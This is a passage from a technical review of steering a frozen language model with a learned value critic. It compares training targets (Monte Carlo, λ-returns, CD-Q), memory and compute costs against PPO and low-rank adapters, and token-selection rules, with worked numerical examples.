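The single step can also be repeated. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) steers the model with a first critic, collects the resulting texts, and trains the critic again on their rewards. The policy is then no longer fixed, but it changes once per round instead of at every update, and Liu and colleagues stop after two rounds. Zhou and colleagues also collect data in two rounds, but their steered policy writes only the beginning of each text and the frozen model finishes it. The critic therefore trains on new openings, while the function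 it has to learn stays the same.

### Behaviour the base model almost never shows

A critic can learn only from the texts in its rollouts. Suppose one in 10,000 texts sampled from the base model earns a high reward. Then 10,000 independent rollouts contain one such text on average, but the chance that they contain none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 rollouts, which would still give the critic only about three good examples on average.

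PPO starts from the same model and has the same problem in its first rollouts. It has an advantage when partial progress earns a reward. If the behaviour takes two steps, each with a 1% chance, and the first earns a reward on its own, then the first step appears in about 100 of PPO's first 10,000 rollouts and PPO can make it common. The second step then appears in about 1 in 100 rollouts. A critic trained once on the base model's texts could also steer towards the first step, but those texts would contain almost no examples of the second step following it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit that their repeated rounds do not remove. Their method chooses among the base model's most likely continuations, so it cannot find good texts entirely outside the model's usual range.

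Kim and colleagues sampled at a temperature above 1 to get more varied rollouts. This flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and the critic therefore learned the value of a more random policy than the one it would steer. Han and colleagues sampled at 0.7, so their critic learned the value of a less random policy than the unmodified base model.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a new behaviour either. Zhou and colleagues tested a route-finding puzzle in which a pretrained model had learned to guess the first step. Critics on the frozen model corrected the guessing, but changing the weights with REINFORCE did not. There were only a handful of possible routes, so the critics had plenty of examples of the correct one.

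### A critic can diverge even when the policy is fixed

The argument for freezing also depends on the critic's training target. A Monte Carlo target is the reward that a rollout received, which stays the same throughout training. Bootstrapping instead trains each prediction towards the critic's own prediction one token later, which changes whenever the critic changes, even if the language model is frozen.

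Even a critic with a single weight w can diverge when it bootstraps. In this example, it predicts w for some unfinished text and 2w for the same text one token later, and the final reward is always 0, so the right weight is 0. Bootstrapping only on the earlier text moves w towards 2w, away from 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.1, so after fifty updates w is about 117 times its starting value. If the data contain the later text equally often, training on its known reward of 0 multiplies w by 0.6 each time, and the two updates together shrink the error.

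In this example, complete texts from the frozen model supply both kinds of update in the right proportion. Texts from another source, such as human writers or a different model, may not. The proportions matter because the critic is then learning the frozen model's value on text that another policy produced. Monte Carlo targets remove the danger in this example, since the target for the earlier text is then 0 regardless of the data.

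Han and colleagues set λ to 0.95 or 0.98 and trained on the base model's own texts, so their training relies little on bootstrapping. Zhou and colleagues avoid bootstrapping because they consider it notoriously unstable with deep networks. This makes their claim of stability easier to defend than Han and colleagues' claim.

### The memory that training needs

Training a network commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory for each trained parameter (weight): 2 for the working value, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages the optimiser uses. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. The sums below are illustrative and omit activations, the intermediate results a network keeps during a pass, which can be large.

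Besides the actor, critic and reward model, PPO normally holds a frozen reference copy of the original language model for the KL penalty. For an actor with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 0.8 billion, the totals in gigabytes are:

| Set-up | Language model | Critic | Reference copy | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7-billion critic | 112 | 112 | 14 | 1.6 | 240 |
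| PPO, 0.8-billion critic | 112 | 12.8 | 14 | 1.6 | 140 |
| Frozen model, 7-billion critic | 14 | 112 | none | 1.6 | 128 |
| Frozen model, 0.8-billion critic | 14 | 12.8 | none | 1.6 | 28 |

About half of the difference between 240 GB and 28 GB comes from the smaller critic, which PPO could use too. With critics of equal size, freezing saves 112 GB. Not training the language model saves 98 GB, and not needing a separate reference copy saves the other 14 GB. Han and colleagues' main experiments used a critic as large as the language model, so the small critic is not the standard case.

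Freezing the language model also means that it and the critic need not be in memory together during training, an advantage the table does not show. The rollouts do not depend on the critic, so a developer can generate them all, remove the language model from memory, score the texts, and then train the critic. With a 0.8-billion-parameter critic, peak memory use is then 14 GB. PPO needs fresh rollouts after every few updates, so it would have to keep moving models in and out of memory to do the same.

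### Low-rank adapters as the rival

PPO can tune a model without training every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) applied PPO to 16.7 million adapter parameters, about 0.2% of the model, and found it competitive with training all the model's weights.

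Adapters also let several models share one set of frozen weights. With the actor's adapter switched off, the same network serves as the reference copy. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts four full models in ordinary PPO with adapters. Its own method keeps only one full model, with separate adapters for the actor and critic. Using a single adapter for both saved a little more memory but performed worse.

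In the sum above, such an arrangement needs 14 GB for the shared model, about 0.5 GB for two adapters of 16.7 million parameters each, and 1.6 GB for the separate reward model. The total is 16 GB, compared with 28 GB for a frozen model with a fully trained small critic, or about 17 GB if the small critic is trained with an adapter instead. Memory for weights is therefore a weak reason to freeze the language model. Freezing still saves memory for activations, because training an adapter inside a 7-billion-parameter model needs a backward pass through that model, while training a separate small critic needs one only through the critic.

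The evidence that adapters lose little in reinforcement learning has grown stronger. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that they match full training even at small ranks, and attributes this to how little capacity reinforcement learning needs. Adapters do need different settings. The lab's *lora primer* recommends a learning rate about ten times higher than for full training, and the 2023 PPO experiment lost about six points of win rate when a scaling factor was left at its default. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways, so models that score the same on the trained task may behave differently elsewhere.

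Adapters also weaken the argument about damage, since removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. They don't solve the moving-target problem, because the policy still changes as its adapter trains. Han and colleagues used adapters for both PPO and their critics, and their PPO runs on chat were still unstable.

### Computation in training and in use

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights. Adapters avoid nearly all of that half, so training them takes about four of the six operations. This is why *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines result, gives a figure of about 67% of the computation of full training.

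For the models in the table, with one training pass over each rollout, PPO with a 7-billion-parameter critic takes about 114 billion operations per token: 14 billion to generate it, 14 billion for the reference copy, 1.6 billion for the reward model, and 42 billion each to train the actor and critic. Adapters reduce the total to about 86 billion. Freezing the language model and training a 0.8-billion-parameter critic takes about 20 billion, including 14 billion for generation. The developer can also keep the texts and score them again for a different reward, which takes less than half as many operations as the first.

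Repeated rounds of training reduce this saving. For an 8-billion-parameter language model and a critic of about one billion parameters, Liu and colleagues estimate that DPO needs 16 times as much computation per training batch as a critic trained once. Their own method samples four texts per prompt and runs two rounds, so it needs eight times as much computation as the critic trained once and half as much as DPO.

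Steering pays for cheap training with extra work on every token it generates. Let m be the language model's cost per token and n the critic's. The critic can store its results for the text so far, so each extra candidate costs it only one more token, and scoring k candidates brings the total to

$$m + kn.$$

With k = 20 and a critic that uses a tenth as much compute as the language model, generation takes three times as much compute as it does without the critic. With a critic as large as the language model, as in Han and colleagues' main experiments, it takes 21 times as much. Best-of-128 still takes at least six times as much compute as this by their estimate, and about 4.4 times as long when measured on one GPU. Because compute grows with k, researchers score only the tokens to which the base model assigns the highest probability, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*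 (2026) still does so.

The critic adds proportionally less compute as the language model grows. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter critic to steer a 70-billion-parameter model. At those sizes, scoring twenty candidates per token would add only about 29% to the compute used for generation.

Whether steering or training the language model takes less compute overall depends on how much text the developer will generate. Suppose PPO and the 0.8-billion-parameter critic each train on 100,000 rollouts of 200 tokens. PPO takes about 94 billion more operations per training token, while steering with twenty candidates adds 32 billion to every token generated afterwards. PPO therefore takes less compute overall after about 290,000 replies of 200 tokens, or about 200,000 if it uses adapters. A busy chat service could generate that many replies in a day, but a researcher comparing rewards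 may never do so.

These figures assume that the first PPO run works. If PPO is unstable and it takes twenty full runs to get a good one, the crossover moves to about seven million replies. The number of runs a developer expects to need can therefore affect the estimated cost more than any other number here.

### Several rewards at once

Kim and colleagues describe critics as interchangeable parts, one for each property a user might want. Han and colleagues extend this by adding critics together. The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their expected values, so a user can combine separately trained critics for, say, accuracy and brevity, and change the balance without retraining.

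This holds for the ordinary value but not for the corrected one. Suppose half of the base model's texts score 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and the other half score the reverse. Every text has a combined reward of 1, so the corrected value of the combination is also 1. But at β = 5, the corrected value of each reward alone is 0.86, and the two add up to 1.73. A value above 1 would require some texts to be both accurate and brief, and none are. Anyone who wants both the corrected value and adjustable combinations has to train a critic on each combination or accept the error.

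Each critic also adds computation to every token. If three critics each score twenty candidates, and scoring one candidate takes a tenth of the language model's computation per token, generation takes seven times as much computation as it did without them. Sometimes one critic can cover several properties. Kim and colleagues gave theirs the desired topic as part of its input, trained it on seven topics, and found that it often worked on others.

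Adapters are similarly convenient, since a developer can store one for each reward and load whichever a user wants. But each adapter needs its own PPO run, and adding two adapters together may not maximise the sum of their rewards.

### Steering a model without its weights

Unlike PPO and adapters, steering does not need access to the language model's weights. Han and colleagues used it to push GPT-3.5, a commercial OpenAI model, towards correct calls to a property-search program. They collected responses to 8,000 example queries, scored each as a success or failure, and trained a 1-billion-parameter critic on the results. At each token, OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely candidates. Han and colleagues added the critic's values to these and chose the candidate with the highest total.

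The formula m + kn leaves out some drawbacks of steering from outside. The user's machine chooses each token, so a 200-token reply can take 200 requests, each containing all the text so far. The critic also cannot promote a token that the interface does not list.

Commercial access to log-probabilities has since become less consistent. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows a working request for the top twenty log-probabilities from a GPT-4.1 model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message refusing such requests for reasoning models, which write long hidden reasoning before they answer. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting log-probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off. These are users' reports and the rules may have changed, but they suggest that steering such a model from outside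 may mean giving up the reasoning that makes it worth using.

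## Training the critic

A critic for a frozen language model learns by ordinary regression on texts the model has generated. It takes a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the response so far, and outputs one number that estimates the prefix's value. The regression target is hard to obtain because the true value of a prefix is unobservable. A rollout gives the reward of only one of the many texts that could have followed.

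### The procedure

1. Choose prompts like those the steered model will receive, and set some aside for checking.
2. Sample at least one complete response to each remaining prompt from the frozen model.
3. Score each finished response with the reward model.
4. Compute a target for every prefix of every response.
5. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the targets.
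6. On the held-out prompts, compare the critic's predictions with the average reward of several fresh completions.

In pseudocode, with the λ that mixes predictions and rewards:

```
# Collect the data once
for each training prompt x:
    y = a response of T tokens sampled from the frozen model
    R = reward_model(x, y)
    store (x, y, R)

# Train the critic on the stored texts
for each stored (x, y, R), over one or more passes:
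    for t = 1 to T:
        v[t] = critic(x, first t tokens of y)
    target[T] = R
    for t = T-1 down to 1:
        target[t] = (1 - lambda) * v[t+1] + lambda * target[t+1]
    loss = average over t of (v[t] - target[t])^2
    adjust the critic to reduce loss, treating targets as constants

# Check on prompts kept out of training
for each held-out prompt x:
    s = x plus the first half of a response from the frozen model
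    m = average reward of 10 fresh completions of s
    record (critic(s) - m)^2
```

The last prefix is the finished text. The critic needs to learn its value too, because the end token is one of the candidates it scores during steering.

The prompts determine which texts the critic learns from. For their detoxification experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on 90,000 toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings designed to provoke toxic text, and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones. Training on non-toxic prompts alone would probably have given the critic far fewer examples of toxic continuations.

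A 200-token response supplies 200 prefixes but only one reward, so 1,000 such responses are much closer to 1,000 independent examples than to 200,000. The held-out set therefore needs different prompts, not just different prefixes. If neighbouring prefixes of one response fall on both sides of the split, the critic can score well on the held-out set by memorising that response's reward. Memorising is a real possibility when training makes several passes over the same texts. Han and colleagues made six passes over their summarisation data, though only one over their chat data.

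### Monte Carlo targets

The simplest target for every prefix is the reward that the finished text received, which is the case λ = 1 in the pseudocode. The critic $\hat V$ then minimises the average over rollouts of

$$\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2.$$

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor on partial sequences to adjust a language model's probabilities towards an attribute such as formality. Mudgal and colleagues call a critic trained on final rewards CD-FUDGE, after this method.

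For any single text this target can be far from the truth. If the reward is 0 or 1 and half of all continuations succeed, the right prediction is 0.5, yet the critic never sees that number. It still learns it, because the expected squared error of a prediction $c$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-R)^2 \mid s\big] = \big(c - V(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s).$$

Only the first part depends on the prediction $c$, and it is smallest when $c$ equals the true value. Mudgal and colleagues use the same argument to prove that, on average, the gradient equals the one the developer would get by training on the true values. They also prove that training reaches the best critic, but only under the assumption that the loss has no suboptimal stationary points, which deep networks do not guarantee.

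Training can't remove the second part of the error, because it comes from variation in the rewards. In the two-token example, even a perfect critic would have a squared error of 0.108 at the start and 0.084 after the first token. A loss of 0.1 could therefore mean a perfect critic or a bad one, depending on how much the rewards vary.

The noise also makes small differences hard for the critic to learn. Suppose two candidate tokens lead to success with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52. Separating them by two standard errors through sampling alone takes about 5,000 continuations of each. A critic rarely sees the same long prefix twice, so it has to learn such differences by generalising from similar texts.

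*Le Critique* (2026) trains critics alongside a changing language model using Monte Carlo targets, and notes that these targets are unbiased but can have high variance. There the critic is a baseline, so its errors make the policy gradient noisier without biasing it. A steering critic's errors directly change the token probabilities, so the argument for accepting those errors is weaker.

### Targets that use the critic's own predictions

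Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by replacing part of the final reward with the critic's prediction one token later. The λ target does this recursively, working backwards from the end:

$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}, \qquad G_T = R.$$

For example, a four-token response might receive a final reward of 0.9, while the critic currently predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 after the successive tokens. With λ = 0.95, the target after the third token is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.89. The target after the second token is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.87, and the target after the first is computed the same way.

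| Prefix ends after | Current prediction | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.7 |
| Token 4 (end) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0 the target after the second token is 0.4, so training lowers that prediction even though the text turned out well. This is an improvement if the 0.4 is accurate, since the good ending was then partly luck. If the 0.4 is wrong, training copies the error to the preceding prediction. The reward affects only the last prediction at first, and reaches earlier ones through further updates. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses this one-step form on a fixed model's own responses to train a predictor of how difficult a question is for that model.

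As with GAE, the actual reward counts for less at early tokens in longer texts, because its share of a target is λ raised to the number of tokens remaining. With λ at 0.95, that share is below half when 14 or more tokens remain, and with λ at 0.98, when 35 or more remain. λ would have to be about 0.9965 to keep the share at one half for the first token of a 200-token reply. With Han and colleagues' settings of 0.95 and 0.98, the targets for early tokens in long replies therefore come mostly from bootstrapping.

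Treating the targets as constants also matters, because otherwise the gradient changes the later prediction as well as the earlier one and pulls the two together. In the two-token example with λ = 0, and with the finished texts held at their true rewards, training would then settle on 0.58 for A and 0.41 for B. The correct values are 0.70 and 0.36, so the difference that steering depends on would be halved.

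### CD-Q: averaging over the next token

With λ = 0, the target still depends on which token the model happened to draw next. Mudgal and colleagues remove this source of noise in a method they call CD-Q. It averages the critic's predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s_t)\,\hat V(s_t \oplus a) & \text{if the text is unfinished,} \\ R & \text{if it has ended.} \end{cases}$$

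Suppose that after the first token of the example, the base model gave a probability of 0.5 to the token it drew and 0.5 to one alternative. If the critic predicts 0.6 after the drawn token and 0.3 after the alternative, the CD-Q target is 0.45 and the λ = 0 target is 0.6.

The average in a CD-Q target does not depend on which token actually comes next, so the training texts can come from people or from another model. Monte Carlo targets on such texts would train the critic to predict how those writers tend to finish. CD-Q targets reflect the base model's choices whoever wrote the text, but bootstrapping on texts from another source brings back the risk of divergence. Mudgal and colleagues mention a modified procedure with a convergence proof, but present the simpler version.

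CD-Q also needs the base model's probabilities throughout training. A developer can keep the model loaded or store the probabilities in advance. Storing them for 100,000 responses of 200 tokens takes about 1.3 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability. Keeping only the most likely few dozen tokens at each position would reduce this to a few gigabytes but make the average slightly inexact.

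The sum also needs a prediction for every token in the vocabulary, which is only practical if the critic outputs all of them at once. Han and colleagues tried such a critic on summaries, with 32,000 outputs on top of a 7-billion-parameter model. Computing the average exactly worked much worse than using the token that the model had drawn. They suspect this is because the outputs for rare tokens receive so little training that they can be almost arbitrary. The experiment shows that an average with less sampling noise can be a worse target when some of the predictions in it are inaccurate, but it does not show that CD-Q fails, because it used a λ mixture and a different reward from Mudgal and colleagues'.

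### Which target works better

Han and colleagues made two comparisons that varied the critic's training target while keeping the general method the same. On chat, they trained one critic on the final reward alone and another with λ = 0.95, using the same kind of data. The critic trained with λ = 0.95 achieved higher rewards at the same KL divergence. On summaries, lowering λ to 0 made the results slightly worse. A middle setting did best in their experiments, but they tested each extreme on only one task.

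Mudgal and colleagues compared CD-FUDGE with CD-Q using reply length as the reward. Both worked well when steering one token at a time, but CD-Q did much better when the critic was used to choose between blocks of several tokens. When they tested how well both critics predicted the length of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, and they suspected that this explained the gap. More rollouts would reduce this kind of noise, so the ranking could change with a larger dataset.

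Theory suggests another possible advantage for CD-Q. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study steering that multiplies each token's probability by its predicted value. They show that small prediction errors can build up over a long text, but not if the critic is consistent, meaning that its predictions are the exact values for some other reward. A critic is consistent when each prediction equals the average of its predictions one token later, and CD-Q's loss pushes the critic towards this. Monte Carlo training pushes each prediction towards the true value separately, so the remaining errors may be inconsistent with one another. Nobody has shown that this explains the results on length, and a trained CD-Q critic is only approximately consistent.

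The same regression can also estimate the corrected value from the previous section, which accounts for the steering of later tokens. The target is then $e^{\beta R}$ instead of $R$, and the corrected value is the logarithm of the prediction, divided by β. This is hard when β is large. At β = 10, the four texts in the two-token example have targets of about 8,100, 150, 22,000 and 7, so a squared-error loss depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring texts. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ordinary value is already the right quantity when the reward is 0 or 1 and the aim is to sample from the texts that score 1.

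### CriticControl's loss and settings

Kim and colleagues call their method CriticControl. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i\, \delta_{t+i} \Big)^2, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The inner sum is the GAE advantage, which equals the λ target minus the current prediction. Minimising its square is therefore the regression in the pseudocode, provided that the program holds the later predictions fixed, which the formula does not specify. The settings are λ = 0.95, γ = 0.99 and a sampling temperature of 2. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues call this training "unbiased and stable". With λ below 1 it is not exactly unbiased, since the targets contain the critic's own errors.

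The rollout temperature can considerably change the values the critic learns. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-token example, this raises the probability of the good ending after B from 1/5 to 1/3. The value of B rises from 0.36 to 0.47 while that of A stays at 0.70, so a critic trained on these rollouts learns a difference between the two tokens that is about a third smaller.

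A real vocabulary magnifies the change because it has so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally. At a temperature of 2, the first token's probability falls to about 0.09. Unless the program also excludes unlikely tokens, much of the text will be close to random. After training, Kim and colleagues generate their topic-controlled texts greedily, taking the top-ranked token each time with a penalty for repetition. The critic has therefore learned how the text ends when the model chooses tokens almost at random, but it is used to steer greedy generation.

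Human evaluators judged only 16% of the unsteered model's texts to be on topic, so ordinary sampling produces few good examples, and it is reasonable to want more varied rollouts. A developer could get some of that variety without the mismatch by sampling the start of each response at a high temperature and the rest at the ordinary temperature. Monte Carlo targets for prefixes after the switch would then be correct for the base model. CD-Q would also work, because its average uses the ordinary probabilities regardless of the temperature used to sample the text.

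Kim and colleagues describe the critic's output as the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which is true only without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.99 and their 80-token topic texts, an opening that is certain to lead to an on-topic text has a value of 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45. Near the end of the text, the same certainty gives a value close to 1. In the detoxification experiment, with 20 tokens, the factor at the start is 0.82.

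If all texts have the same length, the discount does not change the ranking of the candidates, because each has the same number of tokens still to come. But it does weaken steering by the exponential formula at the start of the text, where a difference between two candidates counts for less than half as much as it would at the end. If the texts differ in length, the discount can also change the ranking. A continuation that ends in 20 tokens with a 60% chance of success has a discounted value of 0.49, while one that needs 80 tokens but succeeds 90% of the time has a value of 0.40. The critic would score the shorter continuation higher, although it is less likely to succeed. Text generation gives no reason to discount, and the reward in Han and colleagues' formulation is undiscounted.

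### What a critic adds to a discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a text has some attribute, and researchers steered language models with discriminators before they used critics. Yang and Klein justify their method with Bayes' rule. For an attribute $a$ and next token $x$,

$$P(x \mid s, a) \propto P(x \mid s)\; P(a \mid s \oplus x).$$

The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the discriminator. If the reward is 1 for a text with the attribute and 0 otherwise, the second factor is a value, the expected reward after adding the token. This value depends on who writes the rest of the text, which is not yet specified.

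An ordinary discriminator usually learns from labelled human writing. Suppose that 80% of reviewers who begin with "I expected to hate this" go on to praise the film, but the language model does so only 40% of the time. A discriminator trained on prefixes of the reviews would predict 0.8, which is wrong for the frozen model. A critic trained on the model's rollouts would predict the correct value, 0.4. A discriminator trained only on finished reviews is even less suited to this, because it was never trained to predict from unfinished text.

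Mudgal and colleagues show that this difference disappears if the FUDGE scorer trains on rollouts from the base model, since it then learns the same value function as any other critic for that model. The possible gains come from training on the model's own texts and from using targets that reduce noise, not from calling the network a critic.

When Han and colleagues compared their critic with FUDGE on summarisation, FUDGE learned from the dataset's human labels, while their critic learned from a reward model's scores of the language model's own summaries. The two methods therefore differed in their training data as well as their training targets. Kim and colleagues credit the quality of their generated texts to training the critic on sequential decisions, but the topic results they quote for FUDGE come from a system built around lists of topic words. A fairer test would give both methods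 the same rollouts and the same reward model, as Han and colleagues did for chat.

### Choosing the network

Most critics start as pretrained language models. The developer replaces the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, then trains the modified model on the targets. Mudgal and colleagues built their critic from the same small PaLM 2 model that they steered.

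A critic smaller than the language model can still be useful. When Han and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a 1-billion-parameter critic from the Pythia family, GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones 68% of the time. Larger critics did better. A critic from another model family splits text into different tokens, so each candidate has to be converted back to text and encoded again for the critic. If a candidate ends in the middle of a word, the resulting tokens may be unusual for the critic.

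The critic can instead share the language model's network. Kim and colleagues describe theirs as a steering layer trained with the frozen backbone of the language model. Training takes little computation because only the small added layer has weights to update. But if the layer outputs one value per prefix, the large model must run on every candidate during generation before the layer can score it. With ten candidates, this takes about ten times the large model's usual computation. A separate small critic avoids these extra runs but takes more memory.

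A critic with a separate output for each token in the vocabulary could score every possible next token in one pass. Kim and colleagues suggest this to speed up their method. Han and colleagues put considerable effort into it and found that steering only the most likely tokens helped a lot. The exact limit made little difference up to about two thousand tokens. They also tried splitting the output into a shared value and a separate advantage for each token, with all advantages starting at zero, so that a rare token keeps roughly the shared value instead of an arbitrary one. This worked better, but none of their versions matched the critic with a single output.

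Kim and colleagues trained one critic for seven topics, including space, politics and religion, by pairing each training text with a topic chosen at random. Their reward model, a version of BART trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, can score a text against any topic, so the critic could learn a general notion of relevance. Because the frozen model's rollouts do not depend on the topic, a developer could score each text against all seven topics and get seven training examples from one generation.

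### Measuring the critic's accuracy

The best available check is the last step of the procedure, where averaging over ten completions reduces the variance of the noise to a tenth. Han and colleagues applied this check to critics trained on datasets of three sizes. Going from 32,000 to 96,000 examples lowered the squared error from 0.852 to 0.676 and raised the steered model's reward from 0.287 to 0.411, and the middle size fell in between on both measures. Three points from one experiment cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that critics with lower error on this check steer the model better.

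Steering depends on how the critic ranks candidate tokens, which its average error doesn't measure. A critic whose predictions are all 0.2 too high has a large error but ranks every pair of candidates correctly, while one that predicts the same number for all candidates may have a small error and be useless for steering. Completions sampled at several points in a response, as in *TPPO*, can show whether the critic's predictions rise where the text improves and fall where it goes wrong, but not whether each token in between helped or hurt. A developer could also add different candidate tokens to the same prefix, complete each one many times, and check whether the critic ranks them correctly. Given the earlier figure of 5,000 continuations, this test is practical only for large differences between candidates.

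Mudgal and colleagues used a test that takes less compute. They gave their critics pairs of finished replies from a dataset of human preferences and counted how often the critic scored the preferred reply higher.

| Scorer | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CD-Q | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Reward model | 0.709 | 0.804 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the test pairs, so the critics' margin over chance was about 60% of the reward model's. With 1,500 pairs, the standard error is a little over 0.01, so the two critics are indistinguishable here, but both are clearly worse than the reward model.

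These replies were complete, so a perfect critic would have returned exactly the reward model's scores and matched its accuracy of 0.709. Uncertainty about how the text will end therefore cannot explain the gap. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. The change of dataset may also have contributed, since the critics were trained on Reddit conversations and the test pairs came from dialogues with an AI assistant.

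They consider good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient for steering. Two complete replies can differ in many ways, but two candidates for the next token give texts that differ only in their last few letters. An accuracy of 0.63 on the replies is therefore weak evidence of how often the critic would rank the better token first.

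## Using the critic to choose tokens

At each step of generation, the frozen language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the critic gives values for some of them. A steering rule combines the two into one distribution, and the program draws the next token from it. The published rules differ in how they turn a value into a multiplier on a token's probability, so two rules can make different tokens the most likely even with a perfect critic.

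The token-by-token rules all fit the same loop:

```
s = the prompt
repeat until the end token or the length limit:
    p = the frozen model's probabilities for the token after s
    C = the k tokens with the highest p
    for each token a in C:
        w[a] = p[a] * multiplier(critic(s + a))
    for each token a outside C:
        w[a] = p[a] * default_multiplier
    draw a token with probability proportional to w
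    append it to s
```

### A ratio of values

Kim and colleagues multiply each candidate's probability by the value after the token divided by the value before it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(s \oplus a)}{V(s)}.$$

When the value is the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, this is the same application of Bayes' rule as in FUDGE, with the scaling factor 1/V(s) written out. Suppose 20% of the model's completions of an opening are about food, but the share is 60% among completions whose next word is "organic". "Organic" is then three times as common as the next word in completions about food as it is in all completions. Multiplying its probability by 0.6/0.2 makes the steered model write it three times as often, which matches that increase.

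In the two-token example, the rule raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.70/0.462, or about 0.45. With an exact critic, the new probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling, because the value of a text is the average of the values one token later. At the second token, the rule raises the probability of the better ending from 0.50 to 0.64 after A and from 0.20 to 0.56 after B. Applying the rule at both steps raises the expected reward from 0.462 to 0.696.

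Over a whole text, each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it, so they all cancel:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{R(y)}{V(x)}.$$

If the reward is 0 or 1, texts without the attribute get probability zero and the rest keep their relative frequencies. A graded reward has a milder effect, since a text with reward 1.0 gains only a factor of two over a text with reward 0.5. The rule has no parameter to strengthen this effect.

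The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward in the example leaves their order unchanged but lowers the steered probability of A from 0.45 to 0.35. With negative rewards, the ratio favors worse tokens, and a token that improves the value from −2 to −1 gets a multiplier of one half. Mudgal and colleagues use logarithms that are never positive as their rewards, so the ratio rule would have steered their model toward lower rewards.

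### An exponential of the value

Mudgal et al. and Han et al. instead multiply each token's probability by $e^{\beta V(s \oplus a)}$ and rescale the results to add up to 1. A constant added to every reward then cancels, so only differences in value matter. At β = 5, if one token's value is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 1.65.

The formula follows from a trade-off at a single token. Suppose the aim is to choose a distribution π for the next token that maximises β times the expected value, minus the KL divergence from the base model. Let $q(a) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta V(s \oplus a)}/Z$, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

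$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\beta V(s \oplus a) - \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right] = \ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

Only the last term depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is π = q. Mudgal and colleagues prove this theorem. They acknowledge that its objective, which leaves the later tokens to the base model, is more restrictive than the whole-text objective that PPO and DPO optimise.

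If the reward is the logarithm of a probability and β is 1, the exponential rule nearly reproduces the ratio rule, because exponentiating a logarithm gives back the original number. The match isn't exact because the critic has learned the average logarithm, not the logarithm of the average. With the logarithms of the four example rewards, the exponential rule gives A a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.45.

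### Tokens outside the top k

A program that scores only the k most likely tokens also needs a rule for handling the rest, and a poorly chosen rule can undo the steering.

Suppose the scored candidates hold 95% of the probability and all have the same value, so the critic gives no reason to change anything. If that value is −1 and β is 3, the exponential rule multiplies each candidate's probability by about 0.05. If the unscored tokens keep their original weights, renormalizing raises their share from 5% to 51%, and the model writes unlikely tokens about half the time. If the common value were +1, their share would fall to 0.3%. Both changes reflect the arbitrary position of zero on the reward scale and nothing about the text.

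Han and colleagues avoid this by giving every unscored token the average value of the scored ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \bar V(s)} \quad \text{for tokens outside the top } k,$$

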